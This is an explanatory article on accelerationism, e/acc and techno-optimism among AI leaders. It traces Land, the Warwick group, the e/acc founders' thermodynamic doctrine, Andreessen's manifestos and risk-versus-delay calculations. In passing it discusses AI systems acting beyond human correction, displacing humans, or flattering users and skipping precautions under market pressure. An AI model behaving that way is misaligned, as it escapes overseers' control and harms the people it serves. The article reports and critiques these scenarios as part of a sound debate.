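# Accelerationism and techno-optimism among AI company leaders and staff

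## What accelerationism means, and where it came from before 2022

Accelerationism is the view that people should speed up technological and economic change. Philosophers use the word for a family of theories about intensifying capitalism, some of which aim to end capitalism that way. In the AI industry it usually means effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began on Twitter in 2022 and calls for AI development without imposed limits. Many people in the industry want AI sooner but have never called themselves accelerationists. Using one word for all these views causes much confusion.

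The dispute centres on the frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are also frontier labs. Training a frontier model costs so much that a lab needs either a very rich parent company or outside investors. This is why venture capitalists play a large part in the argument about the pace of research.

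### Four positions on speed, risk and regulation

Effective accelerationists (e/acc) want AI built as fast as possible. According to Texas Public Radio's September 2026 guide to the factions, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, they expect AI to advance medicine, raise productivity and living standards, and take over dangerous work. They play down critics' fears about safety and oppose regulation because they think it would hold back those benefits. Pérez-Urbina (2025), a critic, describes e/acc in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* as a moral imperative to accelerate technological change "at all costs". This description captures the movement's distinctive belief that speed is a duty.

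Techno-optimism is an older and less demanding view than accelerationism. A techno-optimist believes that technology is the main source of human welfare and will on balance keep improving it. Techno-optimists can still disagree about how fast a company should go, how large the risks are, or whether a regulator should test a product first. Someone can think vaccines are among the best things people have ever made and still want trials before a new one goes on sale. Pérez-Urbina distinguishes this outlook from a stronger doctrine, an excessive trust in technology that reinforces itself. A person frames a social problem as a technical one, looks for a single technical fix, and assumes that it is better than any other remedy. If the fix appears to work, the person trusts technology more and sees the next problem as technical too.

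A conditional optimist expects very large benefits from AI but would slow it under stated conditions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fits the description because he joined the calls for a slowdown in September 2026. Almost every AI executive concedes some risk, so the stated conditions are what set this group apart. Pérez-Urbina coded 14 texts that influential AI figures published between 2017 and 2025, scoring each for and against the doctrine. The figures' views ranged widely, and some came close to what Pérez-Urbina calls "Benign Techno-Optimism", a self-aware and tempered form. But a common tactic was to acknowledge a danger only to introduce a proposal for more technology. An executive who does that has not said what would make them stop. The study is useful for interpreting executives' statements, but 14 texts scored by one author cannot show how many leaders hold each view,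 and Pérez-Urbina warns that the scores do not measure anyone's beliefs.

The "tech right" agrees with e/acc about speed and safety but also wants the United States to dominate AI. Its members argue that regulation could slow American companies and let China overtake them. Texas Public Radio counts among them David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In principle, a breakthrough at a Chinese lab would be a gain for someone who wants speed for humanity's sake but a loss for someone who wants American dominance. This difference is hard to see in debates over whether Washington should regulate American labs, because both groups oppose it.

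The arguments are easier to sort into groups than the people who make them. Texas Public Radio places Andreessen on the tech right, but the philosopher Vincent Lê writes in *The no-human future* (2026) that Andreessen also identified himself online as an effective accelerationist.

### Effective altruism and existential risk

Effective altruism (EA), the movement whose name e/acc plays on, tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It took shape around 2010, and its early members mostly asked which charities did the most for the world's poorest people per dollar. Many later turned to dangers that could affect everyone, including future generations, such as pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI, and EA donors became important funders of AI safety research. Holden Karnofsky founded one of the main funders, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). He now works at Anthropic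 and is married to Daniela Amodei, who co-founded it with her brother Dario. Such ties help explain why people who attack EA tend to attack Anthropic too. EA's reputation suffered in 2023, when a jury convicted the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent EA supporter, of fraud. Accelerationists call effective altruists, and anyone else who fears AI catastrophe, "doomers" or "decels".

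An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The definition treats a disaster that kills half of humanity as different in kind from one that kills everybody, since survivors could rebuild and later generations would still be born. The fear about AI is that a system more intelligent than people will act on its own and nobody will be able to correct it. Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google, whose work helped to launch modern AI, has warned of this for several years. Longtermism, the view that the long-run future matters enormously, can support caution about such risks, but Pérez-Urbina points out that it can also support the claim that humanity needs artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work) to have a good future at all.

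The label "doomer" doesn't fit every critic of rapid AI development, because not all of them fear extinction. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, belongs to a camp that focuses on the harms AI already causes, such as bias and surveillance. Some in that camp regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, worries about lost jobs and the power of technology companies.

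### Nick Land and the Warwick group

Philosophical accelerationism started among people who wanted capitalism to end. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the French thinkers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether the revolutionary path was to withdraw from the world market, as some economists were advising poor countries to do, or to go further into the market's own movement. They called this movement deterritorialization, the process by which trade and industry detach people, goods and customs from the places and rules that held them. They suggested that this process had perhaps not gone far enough. Marx had voiced a similar thought in 1848, when he told an audience that he favoured free trade because it hastened the social revolution.

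The English philosopher Nick Land took the idea in a new direction. Land taught at the University of Warwick, where in 1995 he and Sadie Plant, a "cyberfeminist" philosopher, set up the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit. Its members mixed French theory with science fiction, dance music and the occult. In Lê's account, Land always wanted to undermine human self-importance, but he changed his mind about how that would happen. Around 1988 he looked to an uprising against capitalism. By 1993 he had decided that capitalism's own technology would do it more thoroughly, ending in a superintelligence that would make human thought look small and accidental. In 1993 he described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future", a line d'Ancona quotes in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, and a year later he wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

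Land did not call any of this accelerationism. Benjamin Noys, a critic of the idea, coined the term in its present sense in his 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative*. Marx had said that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital itself. In Noys's definition, which Alex Williams quotes in e-flux, accelerationists reply that one must crash through this barrier by turning capitalism against itself. Noys was describing Deleuze, Guattari and some of their French contemporaries, and according to Lê he made the link to Land explicit only in a second book, in 2014. By then, according to *A Marxist heresy?* in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, some on the left had adopted Noys's label for a programme of their own. In 2013, Williams and Nick Srnicek published a manifesto that proposed continuing technological acceleration without capitalism.

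Land thought this impossible, and he explained why in his 2017 essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, which the blog Obsolete Capitalism (2017) reposted. He borrows the idea of feedback from control engineering. A thermostat uses negative feedback to correct changes in temperature, whereas positive feedback amplifies a change. Land holds that commerce and industry form a positive feedback loop, each stimulating the other, and that the loop becomes more automatic as it tightens. In his account, it has no purpose beyond its own growth, and "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master." People might still try to slow the process, but the time for deciding anything shrinks as it speeds up, so by the time the public begins to debate acceleration, it is probably too late.

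This is a prediction, not a moral argument for speed. Such an argument would need someone who benefits and someone who can choose, and Land supplies neither. He promises no cures or prosperity, and if people do not steer the process, there is little point in urging them to speed it up.

He does more than forecast. He writes that the point of analysing capitalism is "to do more of it", and Lê calls his early thought an "ecstatic philosophy of human extinction". He welcomes the outcome, but in the 2017 essay he gives other people no reason to want it. The Warwick group's idea of "hyperstition" blurs the line between prediction and advocacy a little further. *Hyperstition Myth Science Cyclops* explains hyperstitions as narratives that make themselves real through feedback loops. A forecast of unstoppable AI would be one if it drew money and talent into AI.

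Land's claim is hard to test as a forecast because he gives no dates or quantities. He also defines anything that reliably feeds acceleration as capital, so no evidence could show acceleration happening outside capitalism. He uses this definition to dismiss the left-wing version of accelerationism. His claim that nobody steers acceleration can be checked. The AI chief executives who called for a slowdown in September 2026 evidently thought somebody could steer it, though their call alone doesn't show that they were right.

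Silicon Valley seems to have borrowed mostly imagery from Land. Andreessen lists him as a "patron saint" of his thinking, according to The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, and Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, says that e/acc borrows ideas from Land and from science fiction. Andreessen's 2023 manifesto also has a "techno-capital machine", but his "works for us", the reverse of what Land said about hosts and masters. Lê concludes that the technologists have misunderstood Land. Prospect's *Nick Land the alt writer* is similarly wary of crediting him with political influence, and finds that his resemblance to Bannon may amount to a shared excitement about huge, fast things.

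"Accelerationism" is also the name of a different, militant far-right ideology whose followers commit violence in the hope of causing racial conflict and social collapse.

### The Californian Ideology

Silicon Valley had its own optimism long before anyone there quoted Land, and the best-known name for it also came from hostile critics in Britain. In 1995 Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron published "The Californian Ideology" in *Mute* magazine and on an internet mailing list. They argued that the technology industry had combined the anti-authoritarian spirit of the 1960s counterculture with free-market economics. These do not obviously belong together, but they were joined by technological determinism, the belief that technology drives social change of its own accord. *The Californian Ideology Revisited* (Uluorta and Quill, 2022) also puts that belief at the root of the ideology. On this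 view, computer networks were bound to liberate the individual, so nobody needed to wait for governments or ask who would own the networks.

Barbrook and Cameron disputed the history behind this as well as the forecast. Californian entrepreneurs liked to credit free enterprise with the computer revolution, but Barbrook and Cameron argued that public money had paid for much of it. The industry's admirers dismissed them as "looney lefties", according to the publisher's description of *The Internet Revolution*, a later book edition of the essay. But Barbrook appears more ambivalent than hostile towards his subject in *Polemic Becomes Canon* (Schneider, 2023), an interview about how the essay came to be written.

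California also had transhumanists, such as the Extropians of the 1990s, who hoped to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body. Some came close to Land's conclusion and thought humanity was destined to give way to machines. *Accelerationism, amphetamine philosophy, and the Death Trip*, from the blog Philosophy for Life, attributes the difference to temperament. In its account, transhumanists worship intelligence and picture the machines as glorious successors, while Land seems to be moved by a hatred of the human condition. This is one blogger's impression, but it fits what Land wrote in the 1990s, and it suggests why a Californian audience could adopt his idea of a runaway machine while leaving out human extinction.

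Land and the Californians share a determinism that is hard to reconcile with political campaigning. If nobody can stop the process, regulators cannot do it much harm, and there is little reason to spend money fighting them. Accelerationists who do fight regulation must hold a weaker belief, that people can delay the technology and that the delay is harmful enough to be worth preventing. They need an argument about whom the delay would harm. Land did not need one because he thought nobody was in a position to wait.

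## Effective accelerationism, 2022–2023: its founders and doctrine

Effective accelerationism grew out of late-night conversations between pseudonymous Twitter users. Early in the Covid pandemic, a physicist at a large technology company was posting as "Beff Jezos" and joining discussions on Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio feature. Many of the other regulars also worked in Big Tech, according to *Tech Strikes Back* (2024), Nadia Asparouhova's sympathetic account of the movement in The New Atlantis. They found their employers unambitious and used pseudonyms so they could complain without getting into trouble at work.

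In May 2022 four pseudonymous accounts, @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle, published the first known e/acc newsletter. Jezos announced the movement on Twitter the same month, in a post he later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost". In early 2023 he and bayeslord described the movement's origins in a Twitter Space with Marc Andreessen, informally transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). They remembered groups of five to twenty people talking at three or four in the morning. The group bonded over mocking effective altruists, whom they saw as "hall monitors" for civilisation, and chose the name e/acc to troll them.

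Bayeslord also had a more serious worry, that someone might really try to create a world government with total surveillance. Bayeslord thought the philosopher Nick Bostrom had recommended this in a 2019 paper on what it would take to keep civilisation safe if some future technology made it easy for a few people to destroy it, though Bostrom's conclusion was more conditional. The worry arose after Bayeslord read the paper and then watched Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist donor, gain political influence.

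### Builders as heroes

Jezos described e/acc as a culture he had deliberately designed. He had talented friends who had read so much about AI catastrophe that they had become depressed, and he wanted "a viral ideology of positivity" to counter this. He also thought that big technology companies taught their engineers to hate themselves. He recalled thinking, "Let's make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes," according to The New Atlantis. He advised unhappy engineers to quit and start a company.

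This motive helps explain why the label spread among people with no interest in physics and, in many cases, no job in AI. Asparouhova traces their mood to the public backlash against technology companies after 2016, when many people in the industry stopped feeling proud of their work. Bayeslord thought brevity also helped. The founders posted a few principles without the long justifications that critics could have attacked, so people who already had similar beliefs could adopt the name without committing to much. Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, joined Andreessen in adding "e/acc" to his profile.

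In the Space, Andreessen wasn't sure he qualified as an effective accelerationist. He said that the world had suffered from too little change since the 1970s, that slow growth made politics bitter, and that the answer was to "slam the throttle forward as hard as possible". When he asked whether that was e/acc, Jezos replied, "Nailed it," although nothing in Andreessen's summary depended on thermodynamics.

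The founders alarmed some early listeners. The musician Grimes told them in March 2023 that they were "freaking people out" and warned that frightened non-profits would press for government regulation.

### Guillaume Verdon and Extropic

On 1 December 2023 Forbes identified the person behind the Beff Jezos account as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The account had about 67,000 followers at the time, according to Studio Dirt. The National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver compared recordings of the two voices and supported the match. Verdon had not wanted to be identified, but he posted a photograph of himself under his own name the next day. Forbes said that publication was in the public interest. Lex Fridman, who interviewed Verdon on his podcast later that month, called it a "doxxing article" in his introduction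 (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*).

At Google, Verdon had helped create TensorFlow Quantum, a software library for machine learning on quantum computers. He left Big Tech after three years. He sold his car, moved back in with his parents and took out a loan to start a company, and bought $100,000 worth of the graphics chips that run AI models. In 2022, the same year as the newsletter, he and Trevor McCourt founded Extropic, which designs a new kind of chip for AI. Each bit in an ordinary chip is either 0 or 1, while Extropic's bits fluctuate between the two with a probability that the designer can set, which could suit AI programs that rely on random sampling. The company announced $14.1 million of seed funding in 2023.

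Verdon therefore had money at stake in the cause. In the 2023 Space, nine months before Forbes named him, Verdon, speaking as Jezos, argued that accelerationists had a responsibility to make computing power denser and spread its ownership, and said that he wanted AI hardware that did not rely on existing supply chains. He was describing the market for his own company's product. He may well have founded the company because he believed this, and his stories about unhappy engineers suggest that he cared about more than selling chips. But followers who knew him only as Beff Jezos could not take his financial interest into account.

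### The doctrine in five steps

The founders' fullest early statement appeared on 10 July 2022, when Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, offered "a physics-first view" of the movement. Together with what Verdon and bayeslord said elsewhere, it gives an argument in five steps:

1. When an outside source keeps supplying matter with energy, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more of that energy and turns it into entropy, meaning roughly that the energy ends up too spread out to use. The physicist Jeremy England of MIT calls this process dissipative adaptation.
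2. Life is a product of this process, because living things are good at capturing energy and making copies of themselves. Intelligence makes them better at it. Companies, and capitalism as a whole, are larger intelligences that do the same.
3. People should follow this "will of the universe" by helping civilisation to grow and use more energy.
4. AI is the best means, because greater intelligence finds more energy and because minds that do not need biological bodies can spread beyond Earth.
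5. No central authority should steer the process. Free competition among many companies and many AIs will find the most useful systems and guard against the dangerous ones.

Verdon measures progress at step 3 by the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. A type 1 civilisation uses all the energy available on its planet, a type 2 all the energy of its star, and a type 3 all the energy of its galaxy. Humanity has not reached type 1. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that it now uses about 12 trillion watts, roughly a ten-thousandth of what the planet could supply.

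### Does the physics support it?

Jezos and bayeslord derive the first step from a theorem associated with the physicists Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. It compares the chance of a process with the chance of the same process running backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(Q/kT)

Here Q is the heat that the process releases, T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If a change releases heat equal to ten times kT, it is about 22,000 times more likely than its reversal. Matter that happens to undergo a change that releases a lot of heat therefore tends to stay changed, which is the basis of England's idea.

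*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* makes the much stronger claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy. The theorem compares a change only with its own reversal, not with everything else that could have happened. A process with a one-in-a-billion chance satisfies the equation if its reversal is 22,000 times less likely. An exploded barrel of gunpowder will not put itself back together, but that doesn't mean an intact barrel is likely to explode. Whether a system settles into arrangements that dissipate more energy depends on its details, and no general law requires civilisations to do so.

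The philosopher Émile Torres raises a similar complaint in *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* (Truthdig, December 2023). Torres calls England's theory highly speculative, says that Verdon writes as if it were established science, and points out that England does not extend it to economics. The founders bring companies and capitalism into the argument at step 2 with only their own assertion as support.

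The founders also change the subject partway through their text. They first write that life converts free energy (energy that can still do work) into entropy, but by the end civilisation converts it into "utility". Entropy and utility are very different, since a forest fire produces plenty of entropy and is of little use to anyone. If the physics did favour entropy, it would favour the fire as well as the power station, so it would not be a basis for choosing between them.

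Verdon could drop England's theory and keep the more modest claim that rich societies use a lot of energy and their people live longer and more comfortably than their ancestors did. That claim is true and is a decent reason to want more energy, but it doesn't support the idea that the universe tends toward what he wants.

### Does a tendency give anyone a reason?

Even if the physics were right, step 3 would still move from what the universe does to what people should do, a fallacy Torres thinks any philosophy undergraduate would spot. A reader who commented under the founders' text gave the example of a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer, explaining that the will of the universe is for her body to decay and feed younger living things. The doctor may be right about the ecology, but nobody would accept it as a reason to let her die.

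A critic quoted in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, says accelerationists respond to this objection by saying that it is pointless to fight the universe because you will lose. The critic may be unfair to them, though bayeslord did say in the 2023 Space that the process is "baked into how the universe operates". The reply doesn't work, because if the outcome is certain, nobody needs to help it along, and if people can change it, they still need a reason to prefer it.

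A commenter in the LessWrong thread *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)* suggests that the mistake might come about when people begin with ordinary goals, find a measure that usually goes along with them, and then pursue the measure even where it conflicts with the goals. The commenter suspects that a committed accelerationist would instead say that entropy was the real goal all along, and that humans went astray when they began to want love, friendship and survival. Anyone who argued this would have to explain why the universe's goal should outrank what people want.

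The founders give a better answer in their own writings, where consciousness is what matters and growth is a way of protecting it. Truthdig quotes Verdon and a colleague as saying that the loss of consciousness in the universe would be "the absolute worst outcome". They argue in their notes that intelligent life must gain new sources of energy and spread beyond the solar system if it is to last. Many people who have never heard of e/acc would agree at least that consciousness is what matters.

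But it gives the physics a much smaller role in the argument. Someone who wants consciousness to survive needs to know whether building AI quickly makes its survival more or less likely. That depends on how dangerous the AI is, which thermodynamics cannot show. Verdon puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at "zero or near zero". If he is right, building AI quickly adds little risk, but his estimate needs evidence separate from the physics.

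### Does competition among AIs protect people?

The founders trust competition mainly because they think nobody knows enough to plan. They argue that regulators work with crude models of a chaotic system, receive poor information and leave everyone exposed if the people at the top are corrupt. Jezos cited the example of Covid, when China chose one policy for the whole country, while American states tried different ones and could learn from each other's results.

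They back this up with Ronald Fisher's theorem from evolutionary biology, which links how fast natural selection raises a population's average fitness to how much fitness varies within it. Jezos concluded that a society that wants to adapt quickly should "embrace the variance" and let many companies try many kinds of AI. He conceded that this would increase the potential for harm as well as for gain.

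Fisher's theorem describes how fast a population adapts, but fitness in biology means success at leaving descendants, not benefit to others. In AI, the fittest systems would be those that people copy, buy and run the most. These will often be the most helpful systems, but they could also be ones that flatter their users or save money by skipping precautions that protect only strangers. Markets give companies stronger reasons to please paying customers than to protect everyone else.

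Learning by trial and error also requires that errors be survivable. American states could copy each other's Covid policies because no state's mistake could destroy the rest. An investor can back a hundred risky start-ups and do well even if ninety fail. If the feared disaster is human extinction, people have only one civilisation to risk, and greater variance makes the worst outcome more likely as well as the best.

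Accelerationists hope that good AIs will stop the bad ones. Torres describes the idea as having a thousand good AIs to counter one dangerous one, and compares it to the National Rifle Association's slogan about a good guy with a gun. But if each AI had a one-in-a-hundred chance of turning dangerous, a thousand of them would include about ten dangerous ones, and safety would depend on the others stopping them in time. They might manage this if defence is about as easy as attack and the AIs do not all share the same flaw. Large numbers offer little protection if one successful attack is enough to cause a catastrophe, or if every company has trained its models in much the same way.

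Bayeslord made the most persuasive case for the founders' side in the 2023 Space, arguing that if only a few companies have powerful models, anyone who steals or copies one gains a huge advantage over unprepared victims. Spreading capable models gradually would let banks, hospitals and software firms use them to strengthen their defences. The argument is plausible for computer security, where defenders can use an AI to find and fix the same weaknesses attackers would look for. It is harder to apply to biological weapons, because finding a way to make a pathogen doesn't supply a vaccine.

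Bayeslord's argument also assumes that access will spread. Jezos expected companies to train their own specialised models and thought decentralised development would win in the end, though he conceded that large centralised companies had the advantage for now. Bayeslord was less sure, and said that if models kept improving as they grew, control would become more concentrated over the next few years. His forecast was the more accurate one, since the most capable models still come from a handful of companies. The competition that was supposed to keep AI safe is therefore mostly between a few rich firms.

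Central control of AI would give enormous power to whichever officials or executives held it, and Andreessen compared the would-be controllers to the communist intelligentsia. The founders could fairly ask people who reject the market as a safeguard who should be in charge and what would stop that person from abusing the position. But the danger of central control doesn't show that competition is safe, and both could fail.

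It is also unclear whether the founders want competition to protect humans in particular. They write in their notes that they have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and Jezos calls himself a post-humanist. The founders see no need to fear that unconscious machines will displace conscious beings, because they expect such machines to be at an evolutionary disadvantage. But they give no evidence that consciousness helps anything compete. Even if it does, conscious AIs could displace humans, and this would be a success under the founders' theory.

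Their defenders object to the inference that they are comfortable with murderous AI. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a LessWrong post by the e/acc critic Zvi Mowshowitz, calls the accusation a smear and says Beff thinks such an outcome will not happen, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. This defends his values better than his forecast, since a terrible outcome can still happen. The commenter thinks the two camps divide mainly over whether markets have an "inherently aligning" effect. Bayeslord has said that e/acc supports work on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend, and regards it as valuable "reliability engineering". That work would be much less important if markets aligned AI unaided.

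### Torres on e/acc and effective altruism

Torres argues in Truthdig that e/acc and the longtermist branch of effective altruism are closely related, despite their quarrel. On an imagined five-foot map of ideologies, Torres places the two about an inch apart and the researchers who study AI's present harms three feet away. The comparison does not include effective altruists who care mainly about poverty or animals.

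Plenty of evidence supports the resemblance. Verdon wants civilisation to spread to the stars. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, writes that if future people are sufficiently well off, a civilisation "twice as large is twice as good". An appendix to Ord's book on existential risk extends the Kardashev scale to a type 4 civilisation, which would harness the energy of the whole universe. Both camps accept that future minds may not be biological. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known advocate of stopping AI development, founded his research institute in 2000 to speed AI up. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in November 2023, called himself "basically e/acc" on everything except the attempt to build human-level AI.

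Torres traces both movements to transhumanism and notes that Verdon's company is named after a word the Extropians popularised. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* approvingly describes the movement as being about "all the things we used to discuss in the extropian mailing lists". Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, calls both ideologies "a thin philosophical veneer" over the industry's usual impulses.

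Verdon and a longtermist could have the same hopes for the distant future, including expansion into space, and still give an AI company's chief executive opposite advice about what to do now. A longtermist who thinks there is a serious chance that AI will kill everyone has reason to slow its development and to want government help in doing so. Verdon thinks the chance is close to zero, so he sees only the loss from waiting.

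They also differ about what is worth pursuing. Torres accepts that Verdon wants to maximise energy use, while longtermists want to maximise something more like well-being. The two may often go together, but a longtermist would have no reason to want a vast civilisation of miserable people, however much energy it consumed. This difference shows in how each side uses money. Effective altruists give it to charities, whereas Mother Jones quotes Jezos as writing that charity is "a waste" because it does not grow by itself as a corporation does, and that people should invest in start-ups instead.

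Torres is right that the two share an ancestry and much of their vision, and someone who finds the idea of a machine civilisation among the stars repugnant will find them almost equally objectionable. The differences matter more for predicting how fast someone would build AI or whether they would accept regulation.

### Verdon and the movement by late 2026

Verdon has stayed in the hardware business, and Extropic was still developing its probabilistic chips in 2025. Critics still treated him as the movement's leader. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) named him among those behind a false choice to "accelerate or die".

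Verdon's politics have become more partisan. In the movement's early days he said that the old culture war between left and right had given way to one about growth, and an informal Twitter poll of accelerationists found them split about evenly between left and right. In early November 2026, as the US midterm campaign ended, Wired reported a post in which he claimed that the Democratic Party was allying with "Islamo-Communists" to destroy the United States. There is no comparable recent poll of his followers, so the post is evidence mainly of his own views.

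People kept using the label after the Twitter Spaces ended. Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga, invoked effective accelerationism when commenting on Donald Trump's 2024 election win, and in September 2026 Texas Public Radio listed it as one of the main factions in the AI debate. Its membership is hard to estimate because its followers call it leaderless and anyone can use the name.

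It is even harder to say how many of them accept the physics. In the LessWrong thread *What is up with e/acc*, one commenter describes most followers as apolitical people who like new technology, expect it to lengthen and improve lives, and see a ban on AI much as they would see a ban on penicillin. Another replies that many are more openly interested in AI as humanity's successor. The penicillin comparison rests on the belief that AI will save far more lives than it puts at risk, so that each year of delay leads to more deaths, and this belief doesn't require a theory of entropy.

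## The moral case for speed, from 2003 to 2026

The claim that delaying technology leads to lost lives is nearly twenty years older than e/acc. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose work on surveillance later alarmed bayeslord, made this claim on a scale that few accelerationists have matched, but then argued against hurrying.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) asked what humanity loses by not yet having spread through space. He supposed that 10 billion people could live around an average star, and that our supercluster of galaxies has about 10 trillion stars. If so, humanity loses more than 10 trillion potential lives with every second of delay. The number is far larger if future people could live as computer simulations. By this reasoning, nothing would seem more urgent than speeding up technology, even by a second.

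He rejected that conclusion because delay only postpones a good future, while extinction prevents it. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could use them for just one billion, the expected loss from a one-percentage-point chance of losing everything would equal the loss from a 10-million-year delay, which is far longer than anyone proposes to delay AI. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible should therefore put safety ahead of speed wherever the two conflict. Later writers have mostly taken the lesson about extinction from the paper. According to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, they often use the title phrase for the loss that extinction would cause, although Bostrom coined it for the loss from delay.

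All this assumes that people who might never exist matter as much as people alive now. Near the end of the paper Bostrom considers a "person-affecting" view, which counts only people who exist or will exist anyway. The best arguments for hurrying AI start from this view. It requires that people alive today live to see a wonderful future, so it isn't enough for humanity to reach one eventually. These people are ageing, so speed matters much more, and Bostrom says that someone with this view must weigh deaths from old age against the risk of a catastrophe.

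### Andreessen's two essays

Marc Andreessen turned the argument against delay into a political slogan. On 6 June 2023 he published a nearly 7,000-word essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". Shin (2023) reported in Fortune that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. In it he promised every child a tireless AI tutor and every scientist an AI collaborator, and he called developing and spreading AI a moral obligation.

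Andreessen dismissed the fear of extinction as a category error. He argued that AI is computer code that people own and control, and that it has no more wish to kill anyone than a toaster does. But an AI could be dangerous without being alive or hating anyone if its makers specified its goal badly and nobody could correct it, just as a chess program can beat an opponent without having any feelings about him.

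*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* followed in October. In it Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths an AI could have averted, had it not been prevented from existing, are "a form of murder". Several outlets, including 404 Media (2023), singled out the passage. His examples of deaths that AI could avert include those from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, according to TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto*. As Vice (2023) reported, he also lists the movement's "enemies", which he describes as bad ideas and not bad people. The list includes existential risk, tech ethics and risk management.

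Andreessen's comparison with murder fails if taken literally, because a murderer intends somebody's death, while a regulator who asks for another year of testing is trying to prevent deaths and doesn't know whom the delay will harm. But he has a serious point about victims nobody can see. Newspapers can name the patients a new drug kills, but when a good drug arrives two years late, nobody knows which of the dead it would have saved. Economists have long complained that this difference makes drug regulators too cautious.

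The same reasoning applies to people whom a hasty release would kill. Pixel Envy's *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* objects that Andreessen has no equally harsh word for deaths caused by a lack of oversight. If deaths from delay and deaths from haste are both murder, the word doesn't help anyone choose between delay and haste, and somebody has to estimate how many people each would kill.

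### A break-even calculation

About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about 31 million more deaths. The total would be about the same even though AI wouldn't halve the death rate immediately, since treatments need trials and factories, because the delay would push the whole schedule back by a year.

About 8.2 billion people are alive, and extinction would kill all of them. A year's delay therefore breaks even when

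reduction in extinction risk × 8.2 billion = 31 million

which gives a reduction of 0.38 percentage points, or about 0.4. If a year of extra safety work cut the risk from 10% to 9%, it would save 82 million lives on average at a cost of 31 million, and waiting would be right. If it cut the risk from 10% to 9.9%, waiting would cost more lives than it saved.

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

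| Assumption | Cost of a year's delay | Risk reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| AI prevents half of deaths | 31 million lives | 0.38 points |
| AI prevents all deaths | 62 million lives | 0.76 points |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 6.2 million lives | 0.08 points |
| Half of deaths, counted in life-years | 310 million life-years | 0.09 points |
| Half of deaths, with a trillion future people counted | 31 million lives | 0.003 points |

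The life-years row is based on the assumption that each person saved would live another ten years, because most people who die are old or ill, while the average living person has 40 years left. This makes delay look less harmful. But if AI could make old people young again, dying would take as many years from them as from anyone else, and the figure would rise back to 0.38 or more. Someone who expects AI to reverse aging therefore has a much stronger reason to hurry than someone who expects only better cancer drugs.

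Counting future generations has the largest effect. At present birth rates, a trillion more people would be born in less than 8,000 years. Counting them makes a year's delay worthwhile even if it lowers the risk by only one chance in about 32,500. Bostrom reached the same conclusion in 2003 using larger numbers.

In the first case, someone who thinks the total risk is below 0.38% will reject a year's delay even if it would remove the risk completely. Guillaume Verdon's case for speed therefore depends mostly on his estimate that the risk is "zero or near zero." Someone who accepts everything Andreessen wrote about lives saved but puts the risk at 10% could reasonably want to wait.

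### Charles Jones on growth and extinction

The break-even calculation leaves out wealth, which is a large part of what accelerationists promise. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones studied how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. He wanted to find out which assumptions matter, and he calls his annual risk figures "completely made up".

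In his simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that people use it, and each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. The benefit of another year is the extra growth, *g*. The cost is the risk, *δ*, multiplied by the value of a year of life, *v(c)*, which Jones measures in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so *v(c)* is now about 6. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less need of extra money, so *v(c)* rises. They should stop using the AI when

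v(c*) = g/δ

With 10% growth and a 1% risk, *g/δ* is 10, and people should continue until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

How long to use the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks, which economists measure with a number called gamma (γ). When gamma is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare, without limit. The best choice is then to use the AI for 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and humanity has a one-in-three chance of dying out. When gamma is 2, welfare has a ceiling, and the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, with a 57% rise in consumption and a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g/δ* falls to 5, below the threshold of 6, and the best choice is not to use the AI at all.

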